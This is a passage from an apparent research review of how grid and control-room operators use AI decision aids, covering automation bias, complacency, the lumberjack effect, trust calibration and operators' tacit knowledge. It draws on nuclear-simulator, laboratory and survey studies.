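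| Scenario 2, response | 361 | 155 | below 0.01 |
| Scenario 3, response | 788 | 680 | 0.08 |

Reaction time runs from the start of the fault until the participant switches the failed control to manual. In scenarios 1 and 2, response time runs until the participant makes the main correction. In scenario 1, the AI had a smaller effect on this slower, more consequential step than the reaction times suggest. The AI group's reaction times in that scenario also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 131 seconds, more than the mean, so some participants must have been slow even with the advice on screen.

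Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* that the AI group's suggestion box could give the cause of a fault before the alarm sounded, and that it blinked whenever the advice changed. Some of the time the group saved therefore came from earlier warning, and an earlier alarm without advice might have saved part of it. Saving time benefits a control room either way, but it is not evidence that the participants made better judgements.

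In scenario 3, the AI group's shorter response time may mean that it performed worse. Amazu and colleagues define response time in that scenario as survival time, which is how long the participant kept the temperature under control, up to 18 minutes. If the 2024 figures use the same definition, the AI group lost control almost two minutes earlier on average. That would not be an improvement, but the difference was not statistically significant and should not be given much weight.

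### What happened to workload and awareness

The participants' own ratings do not support the claim in the 2024 paper's abstract that the AI reduced cognitive workload. Participants completed the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. Overall workload did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.59 on one test and 0.21 on another). Of the six ratings, only frustration was significantly lower with AI.

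The frustration result could easily be luck. If there were no real difference in any of seven independent comparisons, the chance of at least one p-value falling below the usual 5 per cent threshold would be 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30 per cent. The ratings are related to one another, so the real figure is probably somewhat lower. The study also does not show that workload stayed the same, because groups of this size would reliably detect only a fairly large difference, around 0.8 standard deviations.

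Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2025), in *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators*, later found some physical evidence of lower effort. They analysed 41 participants, adjusting for baseline readings. Pupils were smaller in the AI group during critical alarms (p = 0.003), which usually goes with lower mental effort. Heart rate, skin temperature and skin conductance did not differ significantly. Smaller pupils are ambiguous here, though, because operators make less effort both when a task is easier and when they have stopped thinking about it.

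None of the ten SART ratings of situation awareness differed significantly between the groups, but the AI group had significantly lower SPAM awareness scores for monitoring and intervention, and a lower SPAM index overall. Planning scores were also lower, but not significantly. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that participants over-relied on the AI, while those who worked through the procedures took longer and understood the situation better. This fits the out-of-the-loop theory, but the way the team built the index may have favoured that result.

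Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Experiment data*, describe SPAM ratings of monitoring, planning and intervention on a scale that typically ran from 1 to 5. Abbas and colleagues average the three to get the index, so it doesn't measure how many answers were correct or how quickly people found them. Participants without AI got the questions at around the 6th, 8th and 12th minutes, while the AI group got them right after particular actions. Any difference in the scores could therefore come from the AI, the timing or both.

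The index may also partly measure how demanding the situation was. Abbas and colleagues found that people who faced more alarms tended to have higher SPAM scores, higher workload and worse consequences, which is an odd pattern for a measure of awareness. In the simpler scenarios, the AI group dealt with faults earlier and so faced fewer alarms, which alone might have lowered its SPAM scores.

Another correlation in the study gives a reason to doubt the over-reliance explanation. Within the AI group, participants who followed the advice more closely had higher SPAM scores. If relying on the AI lowered awareness, their scores should have been lower. This result does not refute the explanation, because the group was small and the analysis included dozens of correlations.

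Abbas and colleagues' paper is inconsistent about its main result. Its abstract and conclusion report that awareness increased with the AI, but its results and discussion report a decrease. The scores support the decrease, though their value is uncertain. The eye-tracking data are more informative. During critical alarms, the AI group looked more at the suggestions and less at the procedures, and opened fewer of the detailed displays of plant sections. The AI therefore changed where people got their information, as the out-of-the-loop theory predicts, but the experiment could not establish how much they understood.

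### Whether the participants had any errors to catch

Abbas and colleagues did not deliberately give participants any wrong advice. They treated the AI's control values as "ideally optimal" and measured a participant's departure from them as error. An operator who departed from them for good reason would therefore have scored badly.

The AI's advice was not always right the first time. In scenario 2, the model initially diagnosed a failed control valve. When the fault persisted ten seconds later, it changed the diagnosis to a failed nitrogen supply and recommended the backup. In scenario 3, its first suggestion, to adjust the water flow by hand, did not work, and it then recommended calling the supervisor. Participants therefore saw advice fail, but they did not have to correct it because the AI did. A grid tool working from a wrong line status might not correct itself.

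The conditions also favoured the AI because it never faced a problem outside its design. The researchers could not model the whole plant for scenario 3, so they built a smaller model specifically for that fault. Two of the researchers worked for Hugin Expert, whose software the team used to build the probability model. This is another reason to want an independent replication.

Amazu and colleagues' 2025 analysis helps separate the AI's effect from that of other tools. The experiment had 92 participants in four groups, and the analysis included 87 of them. The first group had basic alarms with paper procedures, the second had prioritised alarms, the third had prioritised alarms with on-screen procedures, and the fourth had the third group's tools plus the AI. Adding the AI made participants faster in scenarios 1 and 2 and improved plant outcomes in scenario 2. In scenario 3, which had the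 alarm flood, the only significant change was that participants acknowledged more alarms. Error rates did not differ significantly in any scenario.

Prioritising the alarms, a much simpler measure, did reduce the error rate in scenario 3 (p = 0.034), but with so many comparisons, that result could also be due to chance. Still, the AI's advantage in this experiment almost disappeared when the alarms piled up. This matters for grids because AI developers promise help with alarm floods in particular.

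Unlike these students, grid operators have years of experience, work in teams and know their network. Abbas and colleagues selected six participants for closer comparison and noticed that the one least familiar with the industry relied on the AI, while the one most familiar preferred the procedures. If that pattern held more widely, experienced operators would be less likely to lose track of the situation but also less likely to get the speed benefit, though six people are far too few to tell whether it does.

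### Does more automation make failures worse?

Many researchers believe that more automation improves routine performance and reduces workload, but that people do worse when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying "the higher the trees are, the harder they fall". In power grids, this would mean that operators are less able to catch errors from a tool that proposes a complete switching plan than from one that only sorts the alarms.

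Even a small effect could matter. Suppose a tool gives right advice 99 times in 100 and saves two minutes each time, or 198 minutes in total. The tool does more harm than good if its one wrong recommendation does more damage than those 198 minutes are worth. A moderately serious overload could easily do that much damage, so the chance that an operator catches the error can matter more than the everyday time savings.

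The main evidence for the lumberjack effect is a 2014 meta-analysis led by the psychologist Linda Onnasch. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, a later defence by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, summarises it (DOA stands for degree of automation). To qualify, a study had to vary how much of a task the automation did and measure performance while the automation worked. It also had to measure either awareness before a failure or performance after one. In the 18 qualifying studies, as predicted, routine performance improved and workload fell with more automation, but awareness declined and people coped worse with failures.

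Wickens and colleagues concede that the meta-analysis included few studies of real operators in complex work, because few existed at the time. Experienced operators could do better or worse than students in a laboratory when a tool fails. They have knowledge to fall back on that students lack, but they also have more to keep track of, so losing track of the situation could have worse consequences for them.

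### The test with licensed nuclear crews

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the effect among licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear simulator, which reproduces a whole control room and plant. The crews carried out realistic procedures with different degrees of support from a computerised system. Wickens and colleagues report that the procedures tested the plant's pressure relief system, and that the crews worked either manually or with one of three degrees of automation, with eight crews in each condition. At some point a valve failed to close, and the crew had to deal with it.

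With more automation, the crews' situation awareness scores rose, their workload did not change, and they handled the failure no worse. Jamieson and Skraaning conclude that the lumberjack effect, in which more automation leaves people less able to cope when it fails, may not apply to complex work, and they warn designers against relying on it.

Wickens and colleagues' most important objection is that a valve in the plant failed while the procedure software kept working. The lumberjack effect concerns failures of the automation itself, such as suggesting a wrong step or not reporting a critical state. A crew with good software might well handle a stuck valve better than a crew without it.

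This objection seems right, and it is decisive for grids. It distinguishes an operator who uses a working AI tool to deal with a tripped line from one whose tool is wrong about which line has tripped. The nuclear study is mildly reassuring about the first case and has almost no bearing on the second. Jamieson and Skraaning also seem to have changed their own classification. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, an earlier presentation of theirs, listed this experiment's performance result under routine work rather than a return to manual control, while the 2020 article treats it as performance in a failure.

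The awareness result is also less certain than it sounds. The researchers used a questionnaire called IPAQ, which asks which plant parameters are important in the current situation. Wickens and colleagues object that someone can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. They would have preferred a measure such as SAGAT, which asks for the actual state. Jamieson and Skraaning had anticipated some of this criticism in their presentation, arguing that IPAQ scores varied between scenarios and that the measure had worked well in another experiment. That shows that the questionnaire measures something, but not that it measures knowledge of current values. The presentation reports a p-value of 0.05 for the increase in awareness, which is at the usual threshold for significance.

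One result did fit the lumberjack effect. The crews reported more of the difficulties typical of being out of the loop as automation increased, and this increase was statistically clearer than the rise in awareness. Wickens and colleagues complain that Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings too little weight. They have a point, but it relies on self-ratings. The worked SART example shows that these can mislead, and people can feel lost and still perform well.

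Wickens and colleagues also doubt that eight crews were enough. If each of eight crews works under two conditions, a simple comparison has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 1.2 standard deviations, which is very large, but only about a 23 per cent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. The actual analysis used more observations, so it may have done better. Jamieson and Skraaning respond that other experiments in the same laboratory had used similar methods and found the expected effects. Still, a failure to find an effect with eight crews is weak evidence that there is none.

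Finally, the study did not measure routine performance, so it could not have detected a trade-off between routine work and failures. This objection is less damaging than the others, because automation that makes operators miss errors is a problem whether or not it also speeds up routine work.

### Other evidence from nuclear simulators

Jamieson and Skraaning based their scepticism on more than one experiment. Their presentation covers another test of automated procedures, in a simulator belonging to the French utility EDF. Routine work was more efficient with automation, and the researchers found no effect on awareness, workload or handling of failures. But most participants were engineers who worked alone, and they did not have to use the software. If every participant worked under all three conditions, the published statistics imply that there were only six. The presentation also lists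 four earlier studies with pilots, air traffic controllers or military staff. Those studies left many relevant outcomes unmeasured, and most of the outcomes they did measure showed no relation to the degree of automation.

A 2009 experiment comes closer to AI that acts on its own. Automation took a simulated reactor from a cold start to 50 per cent power, and crews helped when something failed. The crews were not used to automation that controlled the whole plant, and the experiment varied how much the automation displayed about itself. The researchers expected crews to fall out of the loop. They searched the performance data for unusually poor results and found 17 probable cases, against 127 in which the crews seemed to be keeping up. After experts reviewed the 17 cases, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected decline had not occurred.

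This is interesting because the automation did nearly everything, but a search for outliers finds only crews who did much worse than the rest. If the automation had made every crew somewhat less aware, none would have stood out. A comparison with crews who started the reactor by hand would have revealed a general decline, but the presentation does not list one among its variations.

Jamieson and Skraaning also question whether "more automation" has a clear meaning in real work. In a 1998 experiment, experts had ranked six nuclear scenarios by degree of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce that ranking from records of what the automation did. They counted automatic actions, added up their durations and subtracted the manual work. They could justify almost any ranking, depending on the formula they used.

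Grid tools are also hard to place on a single scale of automation. Genie does extensive analysis but takes no action, while automatic generation control acts constantly on simple rules. A grid company could not use a general law about the degree of automation to predict which of the two its operators are more likely to lose track of. The company would learn more by asking which readings its operators stop looking at once they start using a particular tool.

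Studies of simpler tasks give the lumberjack effect decent support, but Jamieson and Skraaning have good reason to doubt that it carries over neatly to experts. Neither side has shown what licensed operators do when the software advising them is wrong. Loss of awareness would matter most in that situation, and the studies that found no loss did not create it. Until someone does, the most cautious assumption for grids is that operators will lose some awareness.

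A proper test would need many operators. Suppose operators catch 80 per cent of wrong recommendations with a simple tool and 60 per cent with a more automated one. If each operator saw one wrong recommendation, researchers would need about 82 operators for each tool to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. Showing each operator several errors would reduce the number, but people who have just caught one error are likely to watch more closely for the next. Operators in a real control room would have little reason to watch that closely after months of good advice.

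## Why operators accept wrong advice or ignore good advice

Operators may follow wrong advice from a tool, or they may ignore good advice, which researchers call under-reliance. Most of the evidence about following wrong advice comes from laboratories and other professions. The grid evidence about ignoring good advice comes from a test with one engineer.

### Complacency and automation bias

According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a paper that develops a questionnaire for complacency, most definitions require that a person monitors an automated system, checks it less often than some reasonable standard, and performs worse as a result. So an operator who checks one recommendation in ten isn't complacent if the risk justifies no more than that.

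Automation bias is a failure of decision-making in which a person gives a tool's output too much weight relative to other evidence. It can cause errors of commission, such as opening the line in the four-line example because the AI proposed it. It can also cause errors of omission, as when FirstEnergy's operators took the lack of alarms in 2003 to mean that the grid was healthy.

Complacency and automation bias overlap, because an operator who has stopped looking at the evidence will also follow wrong advice. But an operator can also look at all the evidence and still follow the tool's wrong advice, and a reminder to check would not help then. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the research on both and found that complacency arises when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention, and that practice alone does not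 overcome it. Automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals, so a second person at the desk is not a complete safeguard.

An experiment with 24 people suggests that missing a fault the system didn't flag (an error of omission) and following its wrong advice (an error of commission) need separate remedies. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey exposed some participants during training to an alarm system that missed faults. These participants later monitored the alarms more carefully and made fewer errors of omission, but they were no better at checking the system's diagnoses and no less likely to follow a wrong one.

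### Why rare errors are the hardest to catch

Checking takes time and usually finds nothing. It is worth doing if

p × r × L > c

where p is the chance that the advice is wrong, r is the chance that a check would reveal this, L is the damage avoided and c is the cost of checking. Operators rarely know p, so they have to judge it from experience, and each correct recommendation makes it look smaller.

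Experience is a poor guide to a tool's reliability when errors are rare. Suppose a tool makes 20 recommendations a day and is right every time for five days, a run of 100. A tool that is wrong 1 per cent of the time has a 37 per cent chance of such a run (0.99¹⁰⁰), and one that is wrong 0.1 per cent of the time has a 90 per cent chance. The run is therefore weak evidence of which tool an operator has, although one makes ten times as many errors as the other.

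A better tool can also make its remaining errors harder to recognise. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that every wrong recommendation conflicts with some reading, but that 2 per cent of right ones do too, because of a faulty meter. If the tool is wrong 10 times in 1,000, the operator sees about 30 conflicts, and a third of them are AI errors. If the tool is wrong once in 1,000, the operator sees about 21 conflicts, and only one is an AI error. An operator who always blames the meter will then be right in about 95 per cent of these cases, so the habit is reasonable, but the one missed error could put a region at risk. A phone call to the substation might catch it.

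Experiments roughly fit this reasoning. Onnasch's meta-analysis on the lumberjack effect, *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, links over-reliance to automation that has worked properly for a long time before its first failure. In one experiment described in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, people detected more of the automation's failures when it failed more often, but even then they detected fewer than people doing the task by hand.

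### One wrong diagnosis after 18 right ones

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, tested what people do when a reliable diagnostic aid makes its first mistake. They trained 56 engineering students to supervise AutoCAMS, a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. It ran by itself until a part of the oxygen or nitrogen supply, such as a valve or sensor, broke. The student then had to find the cause, order the right repair and control the affected system by hand for the minute the repair took. Meanwhile, they had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared.

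Each reading stayed hidden until the student clicked on it, and then appeared for ten seconds, so the researchers had a record of which readings each student opened. Two to four readings were enough to confirm or refute most diagnoses, but the most complex faults also required the student to intervene in the system and watch the result.

Fourteen students worked without help. The other 42 had an aid that diagnosed each fault. For a third of them it gave only the diagnosis, for another third it also listed the repair steps, and for the rest it carried out the steps once the student confirmed them. The researchers told all 42 that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. In the main experiment the aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then misdiagnosed the next one.

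Of the 42 students with the aid, 18 (43 per cent) followed the wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 without it identified the same fault correctly. Nearly all the students with the aid could probably have solved the problem alone, so the aid made them worse at it.

According to the click records, 11 of those 18 students had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong, while the other seven had stopped checking early. Even if all seven had finished checking and caught the error, 11 of the 42 students (26 per cent) would still have followed the wrong advice. In terms of the earlier formula for catching errors, most of the 18 failed at recognition rather than checking.

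The students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace. The clicks can't show what they were thinking, but based on their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues suggest that some people notice the contradiction and discount it, and others look at the reading without taking it in. A control room that logs which screens its operators open would count both as a completed check.

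In two earlier experiments with the same kind of task, 21 per cent and 75 per cent of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and most of those who did had not checked it properly. Results from similar laboratory studies vary so much that none of the figures is a sensible estimate for grid operators.

The result also calls for caution because the students had no stake in the outcome and had known the system for two days. Experienced operators might notice sooner that a diagnosis makes no sense. But the students had received a clear warning, and the evidence they needed was a few clicks away. A grid operator may have to run a simulation or phone a substation to get the evidence, which may itself be faulty. A good grid tool would also go much longer than 18 recommendations without an error.

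### Does it matter how much the aid does?

The three versions of the aid led to similar numbers of wrong repairs. Seven of 14 students followed the version that listed the steps, six followed the one that only diagnosed, and five followed the one that also carried out the repair. Groups this small could reveal only a very large difference, so this is weak evidence that the degree of automation makes no difference.

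Manzey and colleagues describe a study of pilots that did find a difference. The pilots had to deal with ice on the aircraft, using either an aid that identified the type of icing or one that also recommended a response. Both aids helped when they were right. When the aids were wrong, the pilots did worse than with no aid, even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted the advice. The harm was greater with the aid that recommended a response, as the lumberjack effect predicts.

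An earlier study with a version of AutoCAMS suggests the opposite. Its most automated aid acted by itself unless the participant vetoed the action in time. People who had this aid spent longer checking than people who had to carry out the steps themselves. Perhaps a veto deadline makes people concentrate. But the deadline also put the groups under different time pressure, so the comparison is hard to interpret.

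### Workload, effort and time pressure

In AutoCAMS, students checked slightly less thoroughly when checking was harder, completing 98 per cent of the necessary steps for the simplest faults and 91 per cent for the most complex. With the most automated aid, they tended to open the readings for complex faults but skip the interventions that would have shown whether the aid was right. An operator who glances at the power flows but doesn't run the simulation would be saving effort in much the same way.

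Effort affects whether people correct an error as well as whether they look for it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, and people with more favourable attitudes to AI also corrected fewer. A control-room operator who rejects a switching plan usually has to make another one, which takes far more effort than correcting a label.

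Time pressure can make it impossible to check every recommendation. If an operator has ten minutes to act on three recommendations and each takes four minutes to check, at least one will go through without a full check. It is less clear whether time pressure also makes people more inclined to believe a tool. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI advice to pathologists, finds that earlier studies disagree and suggests that the effect depends on the task.

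*Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, a later paper with the same main title as the AutoCAMS study, reports two experiments on time pressure. Time pressure made people's decisions worse, and an aid reduced this effect only when its advice came after the person had made their own assessment. In most cases, the person and the aid together did worse than the aid alone. People evidently overruled good advice often enough to outweigh the aid's errors they caught.

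### Wrong advice to professionals

Professionals in other fields have also followed wrong advice from AI, or from what they believed was AI. A 2026 review of AI in medicine, *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, to establish the system's credibility, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

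| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a lot, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of these mammograms right. The suggestions were wrong in 30 per cent of the later cases, far more often than a useful grid tool would be, and the radiologists still followed many of them. The AI system was fictitious, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. Rating a mammogram is also a matter of judgement, whereas a grid operator who doubts a recommendation can often check it against a physical calculation.

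*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) gives some reason to expect that operators show less automation bias than participants in many laboratory studies. Several of the studies it covers that found the bias used online workers, who had no knowledge of the task and earned more by finishing quickly. Of the seven studies in which experts did tasks that matched their real work, four found no automation bias and three found much weaker evidence of it.

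Air traffic control is closer to grid operation, since controllers watch a changing system on screens and act before it exceeds its limits. In *Automated decision aids*, Loft (2023) found that people looking for aircraft on conflicting paths did better with an aid than without one when the aid was right, and worse when it was wrong. Together with the pilot study, this makes it likely that wrong AI advice would sometimes mislead grid operators too, though it doesn't show how often.

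Ignoring good advice may be the more common mistake in some settings. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at the US military academy at West Point with members of the public. Participants made an identification, saw AI advice and could then change their answer. One group followed wrong advice at a rate of 9.0 per cent and the other at 3.9 per cent, and both were significantly more likely to reject right advice than to follow wrong advice. Committing to an answer first may have made participants stick to it. In AutoCAMS, by contrast, the students saw the diagnosis together with the alarm, before they had formed a view.

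### An engineer who ignored the tool

*A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's test of ACAT, a grid tool that recommends ways to prevent the overloads and voltage problems that contingency analysis predicts. ACAT uses a neural network and searches for steps that lead from the grid's present state to a known stable one. It was an early prototype that could handle outages on only one network with a fixed topology.

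*Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of ACAT with one participant, a power-systems research engineer with a doctorate who had worked for several utilities and had experience of real-time control-room operation. After a day that included training, he solved seven problems on a simulated grid, both with and without ACAT, on different days. He had an operations manual throughout and could ignore the tool.

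He often ignored ACAT. On a scale from 1 to 5, his average trust in it was between 1.73 and 2.29 in five of the seven scenarios, compared with 3.00 to 3.33 for the written procedures. On his first attempts in each condition, he was slower with ACAT in four scenarios and faster in three, and the tool had no statistically significant effect on his times. One of the three faster results means little because he had solved that problem before and remembered the answer.

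His reasons were mostly practical. ACAT identified substations by the bus numbers in the computer model, while operators know them by name, so he had to translate each recommendation before he could use it. It too often proposed cutting off customers, which operators treat as a last resort, and he solved every scenario without doing so. It didn't suggest switching lines or starting idle power stations, both of which are normal remedies. He also felt he hadn't used ACAT enough to know how reliable it was, and said interpreting its advice took longer than carrying out a solution without it.

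His trust seems to have fallen quickly. In the first scenario after training, he rated ACAT's reliability, competence and clarity about as highly as those of the procedures. By the next scenario, his ratings of ACAT had dropped sharply. This fits Manzey and colleagues' finding that a failure changes people's reliance on an aid more than a period of good performance does.

Wenskovitch and colleagues argue that ACAT sometimes helped the operator even though he distrusted it. For example, when the loss of a transformer threatened to overload lines, he solved the problem with about half as much intervention in the grid as he had needed without ACAT. But he worked on the problem without the tool first, so he may have improved through practice. In four of the seven scenarios, he intervened more with ACAT than without it. He also often disregarded its recommendations, so it is hard to tell how much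 the tool affected the quality of his solutions.

For the same reason, the test doesn't establish that he relied on the tool too little. The researchers did not score each recommendation as right or wrong, and an operator should ignore recommendations that would cause unnecessary blackouts.

One incident shows that human judgement needs checking as well. In a scenario with a risk of voltage collapse, the engineer found a set of actions that removed every violation in the simulator. Working from memory at the console that represented the real grid, he left out one of them, switching a reactor, because he was confident that the others would be enough, and some violations remained.

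One participant is enough to find a design fault. If a skilled engineer has to translate bus numbers under time pressure, other operators probably will too, and the developers can fix that without a larger study. But his distrust of ACAT doesn't show how common distrust is among operators. A sample of one distrustful user is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2.5 to 100 per cent, and this user was a research engineer working alone on an unfamiliar grid.

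### What Nordic operators think of their tools

*Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools* (Svensson, Borell and Osvalder, 2026) surveyed 15 Nordic grid operators. They saw automation as essential but worried about stress, the skills they would need and whether the automation would be reliable. Past experience with outdated systems and too many tools contributed to their hesitation. *Being in Control* (Svensson, 2025), which apparently draws on the same survey, reports that the respondents worked in the control rooms of Nordic transmission system operators, on tasks such as balancing, switching and security analysis.

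All 15 respondents expected more automated support tools, and 12 thought these would make their work more efficient. Nine were optimistic about them and three were not. But nine were dissatisfied with their current tools, and only four were satisfied. One respondent described the frustration when complicated systems "spit out the wrong answers". Another said new tools had many bugs, which took too long to fix.

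Part of the demand for automation comes from workload. The Nordic electricity market is moving from hourly to 15-minute trading periods, and one balancing engineer wrote that staff could not repeat their current manual work every 15 minutes. An operator in that position may depend on a tool without trusting it much, because they would otherwise fall behind.

Another respondent, an analyst, complained that staff "double-check everything" and wanted to calculate once and trust the process. Some of the checks may well be useless, but a company that removes a check because it rarely finds anything may lose the only one that would have caught a rare error.

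Respondents also worried about their skills. One predicted that with more automation, operators would have to learn to fix bugs and understand algorithms in detail, and doubted they wanted to. Others asked for more training for rare events, when they would have to take over from failed automation.

The survey reached operators through a contact person at each company, and not every contact replied. The companies don't disclose how many operators they employ, so nobody can calculate a response rate. Operators with strong opinions about their tools may have been more likely to answer. The survey measured attitudes, mostly toward automation in general, so it can't show how often these operators accept or reject a recommendation.

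### Why a trust score is not enough

Svensson, Borell and Osvalder call well-calibrated trust vital for introducing automation safely. Trust is well calibrated when a person's confidence in a tool matches how often the tool is right. People who trust a tool too much rely on it where it fails, and those who trust it too little reject good advice.

An operator's confidence in a tool has to match the tool's accuracy in each kind of situation, because an average can hide a dangerous gap. Suppose a tool is right 99 per cent of the time in normal conditions but only 70 per cent of the time in storms, and 5 per cent of its recommendations come during storms. Overall, it is right about 97.5 per cent of the time. An operator who always has 97.5 per cent confidence in it is well calibrated on average, but during a storm expects one recommendation in 40 to be wrong when 12 in 40 are.

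Even an operator with the right level of trust in a tool may accept bad recommendations and reject good ones. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations, of which ten are wrong, and two operators each reject 20. One rejects eight of the wrong recommendations and 12 of the right ones. The other rejects 20 at random and will most likely catch none of the errors. Both accept 98 per cent of the advice, and both might give the tool 4 out of 5 on a trust questionnaire.

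Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates a person's general willingness to reject advice from their ability to tell good advice from bad. It measures that ability as

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of wrong recommendations that the person rejects, F is the share of right ones they reject, and z converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. The careful operator has H = 0.8 and F = 0.012, which gives a d′ of about 3.1. For the one who rejects at random, H and F are both 0.02, so d′ is zero.

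Trust ratings are still worth collecting. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites research in which people who trusted automation more monitored it less effectively, so a very high score may be a warning sign. A low score, like the engineer's for ACAT, can point developers to defects. But trust scores, including those for GridOptions and from railway signallers, aren't enough to calculate d′, which requires a record of which recommendations were wrong and what the operator did with each one.

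## Tacit knowledge and the loss of practised skill

When there is no time for a simulation or a phone call, an operator has to judge an AI tool's recommendation from experience. Much of this experience is tacit knowledge, which is hard to test and harder to put into software. Operators build this knowledge by doing the work that AI tools are starting to take over, so a company could lose it while everyday performance improves.

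### What experienced operators know

The most detailed account of this knowledge, *Occupational Cultures as a Challenge to Technological Innovation* (von Meier, 2002), covers local distribution networks rather than the high-voltage grid. It draws on 56 interviews with 71 people at five American utilities and one German utility, and on some observation of people at work.

Much of what these operators knew was missing from the records. Two transformers with the same rating look identical on a diagram, but one may run hotter. A stretch of line may have thinner wire than the database shows because the crew ran out of the right size, so operators put less load on it. One operator with 25 years' experience claimed that a database is never more than 85 per cent accurate. That figure is a guess, but an AI tool that takes its limits from the database would inherit any errors in it.

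Operators also know what the grid normally looks like. Greitzer and Podmore (2008) point out in *Naturalistic Decision Making in Power Grid Operations* that normal conditions depend on the time of day, the weather, current outages and exchanges with neighbours. A flow that is routine on a January evening might be alarming on a May night. Experienced operators pick out a few of the thousands of readings to sum up the situation, such as an area's reactive power reserve.

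Operators can also often tell when a reading is implausible. Greitzer and Podmore list simple checks that operators run in their heads, such as whether the power entering a substation equals the power leaving it. If one line brings in 200 megawatts and the only other two take away 120 and 50, 30 megawatts are missing, and either a meter or the network diagram is probably wrong. Operators also check whether reactive power is flowing from higher voltage to lower, as it normally does. Neither check needs a computer, so both still work when the software is at fault.

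Operators also need to know whom to call. In 2003, the Midwest ISO learned which line was out only by calling the neighbouring coordinator. Von Meier found that remote control had made information from other people scarcer in distribution networks. Operators who threw switches from a terminal sent crews out less often, so they heard less about damaged equipment. They also lost the second person who used to review each step, and overheard less of what their colleagues were doing.

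Interviews are a good way to discover tacit knowledge but a poor way to measure how well it works. Von Meier notes that operators enjoyed telling stories in which their intuition beat an engineer's prediction, and people probably remember those cases better than the ones in which the engineer was right. In one story, an operator went against written procedure by switching in two transformer banks and, according to a colleague, saved thousands of customers from an outage. The story doesn't show whether he knew something the procedure left out or was lucky.

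There is less evidence from transmission control rooms, but it supports the same conclusion. *Understanding Cognitive and Collaborative Work* (2011) describes about 90 hours of observation of 15 operators in a control centre that serves much of the western United States. Schulman and Roe, in *High Reliability Management*, followed the California grid over several years, including the electricity crisis of 2001, and argue that the people who run such systems deserve far more attention in debates about reliability. In a later presentation, *Transitioning to Autonomy* (2015), Schulman lists limited opportunities for trial and error among the challenges of this kind of work. Trainees cannot learn by causing real blackouts, so useful experience accumulates slowly.

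### From a cue to an action

Experienced people under time pressure seldom list their options and compare them. According to psychologist Gary Klein's recognition-primed decision model, a cue matches a pattern in memory, and the pattern brings an action to mind. The person imagines carrying it out and acts if the result looks acceptable. Otherwise, they change the plan or reconsider what is going on.

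Suppose voltages are sagging along one border of the grid while reactive power flows out across it. An experienced operator recognises that the neighbouring grid has a voltage problem and is drawing on the operator's reserves. The usual response is to switch in capacitors, which raise the local voltage. Before doing so, the operator imagines the next half hour and judges whether enough reserve would be left if the neighbour's problem got worse. If so, the operator switches in one capacitor bank and checks whether the voltage rises about as expected before deciding on the next bank.

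Greitzer and Podmore, who adapted the model to grids, say that experienced operators can usually predict which direction an action will push the grid. It is very difficult to predict how far when the grid is in an unusual state, so operators often make small changes and watch the result. When the cues match nothing familiar, operators have to reason more slowly from their knowledge of the physics, if there is time.

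Greitzer and Podmore illustrated the model by analysing a simulator exercise in which operators reconnect two parts of a grid after a blackout. The operators must match the voltages on both sides before closing the breakers. One breaker is open although its indicator shows it closed, so someone has to go and look at it. The exercise realistically tests whether operators will doubt their screens, but industry experts wrote the dialogue. The analysis shows how these experts think good operators reason, but can't confirm that operators reason this way.

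If the model is roughly right, an AI tool's recommendation reaches the operator near the end of this process, as an action without the cue that would normally prompt it. To check it, the operator has to work backwards to the situation that would call for that action and see whether the readings fit. In the four-line example, someone who knew that each line usually carries 135 megawatts at that hour would recognise a reading of 180 megawatts as unusual, whatever the tool predicted, while a newcomer would have only the tool's figures to compare it with.

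Pattern matching can also mislead experienced people. FirstEnergy's operators had presumably worked many quiet shifts when no alarms meant no problems, and in August 2003 they assumed the same, unaware that their alarm system had failed.

### How automation removes the practice it relies on

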